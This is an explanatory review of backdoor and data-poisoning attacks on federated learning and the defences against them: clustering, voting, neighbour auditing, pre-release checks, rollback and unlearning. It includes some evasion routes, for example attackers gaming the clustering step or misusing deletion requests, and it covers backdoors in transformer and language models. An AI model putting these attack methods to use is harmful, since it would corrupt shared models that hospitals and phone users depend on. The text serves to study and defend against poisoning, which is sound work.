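Clustered federated learning groups clients with similar data. Researchers developed it to improve accuracy on non-IID data, but *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) also tests whether it can keep a backdoor away from clean clients.

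Most earlier methods of grouping clients compare their parameters or updates, or check which group's model fits a client's data best. The new method, EMD-CFL, compares the data more directly. Two clients swap feature extractors, and each runs its own pictures through both. Each client then disguises the resulting lists of numbers with a random projection that the server doesn't know, and sends them to the server. The server calculates the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one client's collection of points into the other's. It groups the two clients only if this distance is not much larger than the distance between two samples of one client's own data.

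The containment test used 15 clients with CIFAR-10 photographs. Five clients had clean pictures from five classes. Another five had pictures from the same classes with a small coloured patch in the corner. The patch's colour depended on the class, so a model could learn to classify pictures by the patch instead of the object. The last five clients had pictures from the other classes. The researchers then added misleading patches to the clean clients' test pictures and measured the accuracy of those clients' models.

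| Method | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, misleading patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One global model (FedAvg) | 92.2% | 35.1% |
| One global model (FedProx) | 95.2% | 89.9% |
| Correct groups, set by hand | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| EMD-CFL | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| PACFL (compares raw data) | 97.7% | 84.6% |
| IFCA (compares how well models fit) | 97.6% | 77.7% |
| CFL (compares updates) | 92.4% | 39.9% |
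| FedSoft (clients in several groups) | 96.8% | 77.9% |
| FedEM (clients in several groups) | 96.6% | 57.8% |

Correct groups confined the backdoor completely, but only EMD-CFL produced them. The other methods failed even though the researchers gave them the right number of groups or tuned them to produce it. Soft clustering methods, which let a client contribute to several groups, also let the backdoor through.

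FedProx also trains a single global model, yet it resisted the patch better than most of the clustering methods. Grouping therefore doesn't fully explain these differences, and FedAvg's poor result seems to come partly from how it trained on such uneven data.

The malicious clients in this test also followed the grouping procedure honestly. Attackers who control the software could use clean pictures to compute the numbers they send to the server, join the clean group, and then train on poisoned pictures. EMD-CFL compares each pair of clients only once, so it would not detect the switch.

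The method suits organisations better than phones, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because every pair of clients has to swap extractors. Fifteen clients make 105 pairs, while 10 million phones would make about 50 trillion.

### Regional servers that feed one model

Hierarchical federated learning also divides clients into groups, but it combines the groups' models again. To reduce delays and network traffic, clients send their updates to a nearby regional server, which averages them and passes the result to a central server. The central server still sends one global model to everyone, so grouping clients by region only delays an attack.

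*SHFL* (2024), which proposes a defence at both levels of averaging, called the effect of poisoning in such systems an unresolved research problem. Alqattan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning*, tested this effect on three image datasets with 100 clients and 20 regional servers, each serving five clients. Each client had a fifth of the weight in its region, and each region had a twentieth of the weight at the centre, so each client had 1/100 of the total weight, the same as in an ordinary average.

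Backdoors succeeded least often with a single server and more often as the researchers added levels. They succeeded most often in a four-level system, which had four more servers between the regions and the centre. They also succeeded more often when the malicious clients were in an area that two regional servers covered, presumably because those clients' updates could enter both servers' averages. Errors on clean pictures hardly changed.

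The extra levels may not be the cause, because the systems that had them also trained more. The regional servers averaged their clients' models 40 times in the three-level system and 120 times in the four-level one, compared with 20 rounds for the single server. Malicious clients therefore had more chances to train on poisoned data.

Alqattan and colleagues found that the hierarchy resisted untargeted attacks well. In one such attack, compromised regional servers reversed the sign of the parameters they sent. Even with ten of the 20 servers compromised, errors in the three-level system rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on the two easier datasets and by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10. Such small increases are hard to explain if the system used plain averaging, because ten reversed models should almost cancel the other ten. The compromised servers may have attacked in only some rounds.

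Regional servers also have fewer updates to compare when they look for outliers. With five clients in a region, Krum's guarantee covers only one malicious client.

### Voting instead of averaging

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate model for each group and outputs the label that most of the models vote for. The server assigns each client to a group by applying a fixed formula to its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering.

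A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change only one vote. Suppose ten models classify a picture, with seven votes for "ship", two for "truck" and one for "car". Two malicious clients could at most turn two "ship" votes into "truck" votes, which leaves "ship" ahead by five to four. A third could change the result. In general, the answer is safe from

$$m^* = \left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z}{2}\right\rfloor$$

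malicious clients, where $n_y$ is the number of votes for the winner and $n_z$ the number for the runner-up. (The rule for breaking ties can lower this by one.) The guarantee covers any attack by those clients, including scaled updates and, unlike CRFL's guarantee, attacks in more than one round.

Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, into 500 groups and could guarantee the correct answer on 81% of MNIST's handwritten digits. Each group had about two clients, with around 120 training pictures between them. That may be enough to recognise digits, but most tasks need far more data. Such small groups also weaken secure aggregation, because the sum of two updates hides very little about each one.

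The number of groups must be at least twice the number of malicious clients. If 0.01% of a billion phones were malicious, or 100,000 phones, the guarantee would require at least 200,000 models, all voting on every prediction. The method is more practical for a few dozen organisations. It also assumes that the attack comes from a limited number of clients. Poisoned examples in a public dataset that many honest clients use could corrupt most of the groups.

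### Exchange between neighbours

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each client trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours in a network and averages the models it receives with its own. The clients' models tend to become similar, but there is no single global model.

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe how a backdoor spreads through such a network with an equation inspired by models of epidemics. They give each client $i$ an intensity $s_i$, which represents how strongly its model contains the backdoor. In the next round, it becomes

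$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t) + u_i$$

The sum is the mixing step. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of client $j$'s model in client $i$'s average, and each client's weights add up to 1. $w_{ij}$ is zero if clients $i$ and $j$ are not neighbours.

The factor $1-\lambda_i$ is the decay, where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the backdoor that honest training overwrites in each round. A malicious client preserves the backdoor, so its $\lambda_i$ is zero. The last term, $u_i$, is the injection, which is the amount a malicious client adds in each round and is zero for honest clients.

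A backdoor can travel only one link per round, because clients exchange models only with their neighbours. A distant client therefore stays clean for a while. Suppose the shortest route from the attacker to an honest client has $d$ links. For an injection of $u$ and equal decay $\lambda$ at the honest clients, Pan and Tang give the limit

$$s_i(t) \le u\,(1-\lambda)^d\sum_{k=0}^{t-d}(1-\lambda)^k$$

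The factor $(1-\lambda)^d$ shrinks with distance. The sum grows over time because the attacker keeps injecting, but it eventually levels off. If $u$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the limit is 2.33 for a direct neighbour, 1.63 at two links and 1.14 at three.

However, the proof mistakenly applies the honest clients' decay at every step, including steps at the malicious client, where the equation has no decay. The limit can therefore fail when the attacker mostly ignores its neighbours.

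### Three clients in a line

Suppose A, B and C are connected in a line, so that A and C exchange models only with B. A is malicious and injects 1 per round, while B and C each remove 30% of the backdoor through training. The mixing weights are:

| | From A | From B | From C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B's average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C's average | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

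The equation then gives these intensities:

| Round | A (malicious) | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Long run | 4.62 | 1.62 | 0.71 |

In round 2, for example, B takes a third of A's intensity of 1 and removes 30% of that third, which leaves 0.23. C stays clean until round 3.

If all three exchange models with one another and give every model a weight of 1/3, B and C each have an intensity of 1.17 in the long run. C is worse off and B is better off than in the line, but their combined intensity is 2.33 in both networks.

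The total stays the same because the weights are doubly stochastic, meaning the columns of the table add up to 1 as well as the rows. Mixing therefore moves intensity between clients without creating or destroying any. In the long run, honest training has to remove the 1 per round that the attacker adds. B and C remove 30% of what they have after mixing, so they must have 3.33 between them before training and 2.33 after it. With equal decay and doubly stochastic weights, the shape of the network affects where the contamination is but does not reduce the total. This follows from the equation; Pan and Tang do not report it.

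A real attacker doesn't have to use such weights. Later in their analysis, Pan and Tang assume that malicious clients give almost all the weight to their own models. If A in the line gives 95% of the weight to its own model, B's intensity rises to 10.8 and C's to 4.7. The honest total is then 15.6 instead of 2.33, and B is far above its supposed limit.

### How well the equation predicts real attacks

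Pan and Tang compared the equation's predictions with simulated attacks on 20 clients over 15 rounds. One task was to classify sentences from medical abstracts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The other was to recognise German traffic signs with a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition.

They ranked the clients by predicted intensity and by the attack success rate on each client's model. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the transformer and 0.68 for the convolutional network. If there were no ties, the equation put about 75% and 84% of pairs of clients in the right order. The equation is a useful guide to which clients are most at risk, but it doesn't predict how often the backdoor will work on them.

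Pan and Tang also varied the size of the malicious updates. The attack success rate rose smoothly in the transformer, but jumped in the convolutional network once the updates passed a fairly small size. Clean accuracy hardly changed in either. The difference in attack success may not be due to the type of network alone, because the two attacks disguised their updates differently and the researchers tested different ranges of sizes.

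When a backdoor starts to work suddenly at a certain intensity, that threshold affects which network is safer. In the three-client example, if the threshold is 1, equal mixing exposes both honest clients, while the line exposes only B. If it is 1.5, equal mixing exposes neither, but the line still exposes B.

The equation cannot produce such a jump, because doubling the injection always doubles every intensity. It also puts no upper limit on intensity, while an attack success rate cannot exceed 100%. Pan and Tang acknowledge that steady decay is a simplification. In the earlier experiments on persistence, honest training removed some triggers much faster than others.

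### Where to put the auditors

Honest clients can reduce the total contamination by giving malicious neighbours less weight. Pan and Tang propose that a few clients audit their neighbours' models with secret test inputs. A backdoored model may be unusually confident about random noise, for instance, or some of its neurons may respond unusually strongly to ordinary inputs. Auditors keep a trust score for each neighbour and average only the models they trust. Clients that don't run tests divide weight among their neighbours, giving most of it to any auditors.

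In the experiments, four of the 20 clients were auditors. The researchers compared placing them at random with placing them according to the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, where a few clients have many links, they chose well-connected clients and those on important routes. In a regular network, where every client has the same number of links, they chose auditors that together had as many different neighbours as possible. The table shows attack success rates when 30% of clients were malicious.

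| Task and network | No defence | Auditors at random | Auditors placed | FLAME on every honest client |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Text, regular | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Traffic signs, regular | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 13.7% |

Auditing preserved accuracy better than FLAME did. On the text task, clean accuracy was 69% to 71% with placed auditors and 62% with FLAME. On traffic signs, it was 85% to 86% with auditors and 73% to 74% with FLAME.

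Careful placement clearly helped in the scale-free networks. The evidence is weaker for the regular networks, where results varied a lot between the three runs. With 10% or 20% malicious clients on the traffic-sign task, random placement did slightly better.

The tests also made two assumptions that favour the auditors. First, fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours were malicious. Second, the attackers did not train their models to pass the audit, although they did disguise their updates from filters that compare distance or direction. The exact test inputs are secret, but an attacker could generate similar ones. Pan and Tang also warn that no defence they tested can reliably tell an attacker from an honest client when the clients' data differs too much.

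### Neighbours that check one another

ARGUS, the defence in *Your Neighbors Know*, has every honest client look for backdoors and compare findings with others. In the paper's undefended network of 16 clients with CIFAR-10 photographs, one attacker's backdoor worked on honest clients' models more than 60% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time on the models of the attacker's direct neighbours.

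When a client receives a model under ARGUS, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model choose a particular label. If it finds one that works often enough, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model. It rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar pattern. Neighbours eventually drop a client that keeps sending suspicious models.

The comparison is necessary because a search by one client produces many false alarms, often about clients whose pictures are mostly of one class. Neighbours tend to find the same trigger in a backdoored model, but different, random-looking patterns in an honest one. On very uneven data, clients that relied on their own searches rejected 82% of updates, while clients that also compared results rejected 14%, about the same as if they had known who the attackers were.

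The main test had 16 clients, each with three neighbours, and two of the clients were attackers. The attackers knew about the defence, vouched for each other and tried to incriminate honest clients. The last two columns give clean accuracy.

| Data | Success, no defence | Success, Multi-Krum | Success, ARGUS | Accuracy, ARGUS | Accuracy, attackers known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, very uneven | 78.0% | 17.8% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
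| CIFAR-10, less uneven | 72.4% | 15.1% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 46.9% | 0% | 0% | 43.3% | 48.2% |

ARGUS needs enough honest neighbours around each client to confirm a suspicion. Clients must also know who their neighbours' neighbours are. It searches for small patches, so it doesn't cover triggers such as green cars or striped walls. An attacker might also avoid a match by sending each neighbour a model with a different trigger.

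### Nobody sees the whole network

A central server can compare hundreds of updates, but each client in the ARGUS test could compare only three, and its own data affects which updates it classes as normal. Methods such as FedDebug need every client's model in one place, so they don't work unless one party collects the models. Each client also rejects neighbours independently, so a client that one neighbour has rejected can keep sending models to the others.

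Decentralised training also lets neighbours see one another's complete models, which secure aggregation would hide from a server. This exposes more about each client's data and gives an evasion attacker several models to study.

A client that trains with its neighbours knows which one sent it a bad model, while Google's 2019 server could not link an update to a particular phone. But that neighbour may be honest and may have averaged in the backdoor a round earlier. To find where the backdoor started, someone would have to trace it back from client to client, and every client on the way would have to cooperate.

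## Testing a new model before release and undoing a bad one

A central server can train a global model for days and release it only after engineers have tested it. An attack on the training then has to go undetected in those tests before it reaches users, and engineers can still withdraw the model if they discover the attack later. When clients train with their neighbours instead, no central party checks the model between training and use.

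### Clients that vote on each new model

The first test can take place during training. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) simulated a system in which clients check the global model after every round and vote on whether to keep it.

The method relies on the fact that adding a backdoor, such as teaching a model to label some cars as birds, usually also changes the model's mistakes on ordinary pictures, mostly in one or a few classes. An update from an honest client changes the error rate in each class only slightly. An attacker can try to remove this side effect, but can test the result only on their own pictures, not on other clients' pictures.

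In each round, the procedure is as follows:

1. The server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model and the last 21 models it accepted.
2. Each client runs the models on its own labelled data. For every class, it measures how often the model misses examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. The client calculates how much these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each change is a list of 20 numbers.
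4. The client checks whether the newest change is an outlier. It uses a score that compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. If the score is above the average for about the last five accepted models, the client votes to reject.
5. If the votes to reject reach a set number, the quorum, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

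Clients test only the combined model, so the server doesn't need to see individual updates and the method works with secure aggregation. For the same reason, a vote to reject the model does not reveal which client sent the poisoned update.

The simulations used CIFAR-10 photographs split among 100 clients and FEMNIST handwritten characters split among 3,550. A single attacker used model replacement. On CIFAR-10, the attacker tried to make the model label cars with a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, the attacker tried to make it mistake one whole class of characters for another. None of the voting clients had examples of the backdoor. The table shows the results when only clients voted, with a quorum of five out of ten.

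| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10, clean models rejected | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | FEMNIST, clean models rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1–2% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2–3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

The method worked very well with 20 earlier changes but much less reliably with ten or 30. Engineers would therefore have to tune this number for each task without knowing what attack to expect. FEMNIST was also an easy test in one respect, because misclassifying a whole class of characters directly changes the error rates that clients measure.

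The clients' data helped. When the server tested the models alone, using 1% to 10% of the photographs, it also caught every attack at the middle setting but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and adjusted each update until it passed the same check on the attacker's own data. When only the server checked, it missed a third of these attacks in two of three set-ups. When only the clients checked, they missed 11% in one set-up and none in the others. Clients and server checking together caught every attack.

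Malicious clients can vote too, which makes the quorum hard to set. Suppose three of the ten voters are malicious and four of the seven honest ones notice a backdoor. A quorum of four rejects the model, but a quorum of five lets it through. A quorum of four also lets the three malicious voters reject a clean model if just one honest voter raises a false alarm, and they could stall training this way.

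Andreina and colleagues assume an honest majority and estimate that the method tolerates at most three malicious voters out of ten. Their estimate allows for honest clients who overlook a backdoor, but not for honest clients who raise false alarms. A stricter formula earlier in the paper counts mistaken honest voters together with malicious ones. It would allow one malicious voter if 40% of honest voters were mistaken, and none if half were. The limit matters more for a dozen hospitals than for a phone service where an attacker controls 0.01% of devices, because only about one round in a thousand on the phone service would include even one malicious voter.

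Each model in the experiments took up about 10 megabytes, so a voting client had to download about 200 megabytes. The researchers expect compression to cut this to 20 megabytes. A client that returns soon needs only the newer models, but a phone that takes part only once has to download the full set.

BaFFLe checks for a sudden change between one model and the next. If many honest clients unknowingly train on the same poisoned data, the backdoor may grow a little in each round without ever causing a sudden change. The paper does not test this case.

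### Checks before release

BaFFLe exists only as a simulation, whereas Google used more conventional checks in its 2019 system. The server accepted a training plan only if engineers had built it from code their colleagues had reviewed, it passed its own tests in simulation, and its use of memory and other resources stayed within a safe range. These checks protect phones from faulty programs, but they run before training, so they cannot detect what the model will learn from poisoned data.

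After each round, the server saved the new global model with its round number and summary statistics, so engineers could compare earlier models or return to one.

Next, according to Avent and colleagues, engineers usually train several versions of a model and choose the best by testing them on standard datasets or on devices kept out of training. The chosen model then typically goes through manual checks, a live comparison with the old model, and a staged rollout to a growing share of devices. The app's owner decides the details.

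These tests mostly measure how useful a model is. Google's next-word model, for instance, ranked the right word first 16.4% of the time, versus 13.0% for the older type of model, and also did better in live tests. A backdoor that affects one sentence in a million would not noticeably change either result.

*Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Gorkhali and Shrestha, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for hospitals, with more record-keeping. For every round, the coordinator records the model version, the participating hospitals, the software and privacy settings, each hospital's test results and whether anyone has approved the model. Each hospital tests a new model on its own patients before a small pilot group starts to use it. After release, hospitals keep reporting their results separately, because a good average can hide a failure at one rural hospital. If performance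 drops, all hospitals return to the last approved version.

Their proposal is based on a review of published work, and they leave tests in realistic hospital networks to future research. Individual steps, such as pilot releases and rollback, are already standard practice for other software.

Local testing could catch some backdoors that central testing would miss, provided the trigger occurs naturally in a site's labelled data. In the earlier simulation of agencies that share a surveillance model, one agency trained the model to ignore incidents in poor light. Another agency could discover this by measuring accuracy separately on its own dim recordings. Local testing would not reveal a backdoor triggered by an artificial mark that only the attacker adds to pictures.

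### What a pilot group can catch

Suppose a service gives a new model to 100,000 devices, each of which processes ten inputs a day. The model has a backdoor, and its trigger appears by chance in one input out of a million. The pilot group processes a million inputs a day, so the probability that the trigger appears at least once in a day is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

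Over a week, the probability rises to 99.9%, so the pilot will almost certainly set off the backdoor, but people may not notice. If the model gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, the pilot produces about 50,000 ordinary errors a day, and the backdoor adds about one. If users report one error in a thousand, engineers will receive about 50 reports of ordinary errors a day and one report of the backdoor about every three years. The phones' health logs won't help, because the backdoor doesn't crash anything.

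If the attacker has to add the trigger to inputs deliberately, the pilot may not set off the backdoor, because the attacker can wait for the full release.

A staged release limits exposure more reliably than it detects backdoors. If the service has 10 million devices, the pilot covers 1% of them, so a full release would produce about 100 triggered errors a day instead of one. If engineers learn of the attack another way on the third day, such as by examining the training records, the pilot will have limited the triggered errors to about three instead of 300, even though nobody recognised any of them. But this protection lasts only as long as the pilot. If nothing looks wrong, engineers will extend the release until every device has the backdoor.

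A pilot is much better at revealing untargeted poisoning and ordinary bugs than at revealing targeted poisoning. If a new model gets 15% of inputs wrong instead of 5%, a pilot group that handles a million inputs a day will produce an extra 100,000 errors on the first day.

### Going back to an earlier model

The quickest remedy for a bad release is to send out the previous version again. This removes the backdoor completely if the previous version is older than the attack. But *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server may not know in which round the attack happened, or therefore which version is clean.

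Engineers lose more training in a rollback when they are unsure when the attack began. Google's next-word model trained for 3,000 rounds of about two and a half minutes each. If engineers know that an attack came after round 2,900, they can return to that round and lose about four hours of training. If they know only that it came after round 2,000, they lose about 42 hours. If malicious clients have taken part since the beginning, there may be no clean version to return to.

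*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) suggests settling for a nearly clean model. Its method, Crab, estimates how strongly the malicious clients influenced each saved model and returns to the most recent one where that influence is below a chosen limit. It then repairs that model with the honest clients' help. To save storage, it keeps records only from the rounds in which the global model changed most, and only from the clients that contributed most to those changes.

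Rolling back the model also leaves the attackers in place. Hospitals can exclude a compromised member before they resume training. A phone service that cannot identify its participants has to change something else first, such as the limit on update size, or the same phones may plant the backdoor again.

An old model may not work with the current software either. If hospitals have changed how they prepare patient data since the last approved version, they may have to undo that change too. Gorkhali and Shrestha therefore recommend keeping track of data formats as well as models. Similarly, in personalised systems, a classifier that a phone trained for the new shared layers may not work with the old ones.

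### Removing a client's past influence

Excluding a malicious client stops its future attacks but leaves the effects of its earlier updates in the model. The most dependable way to remove them is to train a new model from scratch without that client. In a large service, each phone takes part only once or twice, so retraining requires little work from any one phone, although researchers often describe it as too demanding for phones. The bigger drawback is the delay, which would be five days for the next-word model.

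Retraining is a heavier burden for clients that take part in every round. Federated unlearning is meant to remove a client's influence with less work than retraining. It is also useful for complying with privacy law, which can entitle people to have their data deleted, including its effects on a model.

*FedRecover* repeats the training without the malicious clients, but the server estimates most of the honest clients' updates instead of asking for them. During the original training, the server must save every global model and every client's update. Here an update means a gradient, which the server multiplies by a learning rate and subtracts from the model. The server estimates client $i$'s new update in round $t$ as

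$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

The saved update is $\bar g_t^i$, the original global model is $\bar w_t$ and the recovered one is $\hat w_t$. The matrix $\tilde H_t^i$ estimates how much the client's update changes when the model changes.

Suppose the model has one parameter. In the original round, the parameter was 0.50 and a hospital's saved update was 0.10. In the recovered model, the parameter is 0.40. If the hospital's recent updates suggest that its update changes by half as much as the parameter, the server estimates the new update as 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.05.

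Errors in these estimates build up, so the server still requests real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests cover about 222 rounds, or 11% of the original work.

In experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and a server that used trimmed mean, a backdoor succeeded every time before recovery. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1% and produced models that misread 7% of ordinary digits, but FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work of retraining. When the server used only the saved updates and asked clients for nothing, the recovered model was hardly better than guessing.

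In return, the server has to store a lot of data. The experiments needed up to 200 gigabytes, and the researchers estimate that a million clients each taking part in 100 rounds would need about 100 terabytes, even with a small image model. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting individual updates. The method also needs the same clients to return for the correction rounds, so it suits hospitals but not anonymous phones. FedDebug's fix-and-replay function depends on similar records.

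*FedTrident* (2026), which concerns vehicles that jointly learn to recognise road conditions, needs much less storage. The server keeps one running total of each client's updates, so twelve clients would need only twelve totals, however many rounds they train. When the server identifies an attacker, it subtracts that client's averaged contribution from the global model. The result is approximate because, as with FedDebug, honest clients' later updates still reflect the attack.

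### Do backdoors survive unlearning?

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to repair a digit-reading model after six of 20 clients planted a backdoor in it. The paper's own method, FAUN, averages each malicious client's last ten updates and adjusts this average to do as much damage as possible on a small clean dataset. It then subtracts the result from the global model, and repeats this for ten rounds while honest clients continue to train. Another 40 rounds of ordinary training restore accuracy. FedEraser, an older method, combines the lengths of saved updates with the directions of new ones.

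| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |

Every method almost eliminated the backdoor, but the three older ones reduced accuracy by four to seven percentage points. FedRecover also took longer than retraining, presumably because the time includes the server's calculations as well as the clients'. The older methods ran with their default settings, so tuning might improve their results.

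FAUN's results were slightly weaker on harder tasks. It cut attack success from 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.2% to 2.7% on news articles, while retraining lowered it to 0.2% and 0.7%. FAUN also relies on a malicious client's recent updates resembling its attack. The study did not include the case where a client plants a backdoor with one scaled-up update and then behaves honestly for 50 rounds, which would leave no trace of the attack in its last ten updates.

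*HermesHFL* (2026) tested unlearning on a language model that sorts bank customers' questions. One participant's 200 training examples all contained the trigger. The backdoor succeeded at least 90% of the time until the server removed that participant's influence, then less than 1% of the time in every later round. In a comparison run that kept the participant in training, the success rate rose to 100%. This comparison does not separate the effect of unlearning from that of simply excluding the attacker.

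Unlearning is meant to do more than remove backdoors. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that it should erase what the model memorised only from the departing client's data and keep what other clients' data also supports. They also cite earlier studies which found that current tests cannot reliably verify unlearning. A method that passes a backdoor test may therefore still leave a client's private information in the model.

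A model with a low attack success rate can still give wrong answers. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), a small white square in the corner of a picture made a model read any digit as a 9. The paper requires unlearning both to disable this trigger and to make the model read the marked digits correctly.

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious client can also use unlearning to plant a backdoor, by misusing deletion requests. Engineers should therefore test a model again after unlearning, as they would a new one.

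### Repair by honest clients

All these unlearning methods require the server to know which clients were malicious. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, developed a repair method that doesn't. They first asked why an attack can persist after the attackers stop. For a single parameter and a single step of honest training, their estimate reduces to

$$\delta_{\text{after}} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_{\text{before}}$$

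Here $\delta$ is the change the attack made to the parameter, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The curvature $h$ is how quickly the slope of the honest clients' loss changes as the parameter changes. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 2, each step removes a fifth of the attack's remaining effect, and about 11% is left after ten steps. If $h$ is zero, honest training removes none of it. Attacks therefore last longest in parameters that have little effect on the honest clients' loss.

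In FL-WBC, each honest client looks for these parameters during its own training by checking where the slope hardly changes from one step to the next, and adds random noise there. The noise disrupts what the attacker stored but has little effect on the parameters that ordinary predictions depend on.

The experiments used clothing images and CIFAR-10, with 100 devices and ten taking part in each round. In about one round in ten, five of the ten devices were malicious and tried to make the model misclassify a chosen picture. When the devices had similar data, the FL-WBC defense removed the effect within one round and lost less than 5% of accuracy. When their data differed, it took up to five rounds. Ordinary differential-privacy noise took longer to remove the effect for the same loss of accuracy, because it disturbs every parameter. Taking the median of the updates did not remove the effect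 within ten rounds.

Sun and colleagues did not test the method against backdoors, but they expect it to extend to them because their estimate does not depend on the attacker's goal. The method should work with secure aggregation, since clients do everything themselves. But it has to run all the time, so the model loses some accuracy even when nobody attacks. The noise could also make the model forget rare words and unusual cases, which may depend on parameters that most clients' data hardly affect, but Sun and colleagues did not measure this.

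### Devices that keep the bad version

A repaired or restored model protects a device only after the device downloads it. Some owners put off updates, and a phone that is offline can still run the bad model and make the attacker's chosen mistake. If 2% of 10 million phones stay offline for a month, 200,000 phones keep the bad model for that month, twice as many as were in the pilot group.

Hospitals are easier to reach, and a coordinator can ask each one to confirm that it has replaced the model. Decentralised training has no server to recall a model, so every client has to replace its own copy. A client that misses the warning can pass the backdoor back to neighbours that have already removed it.
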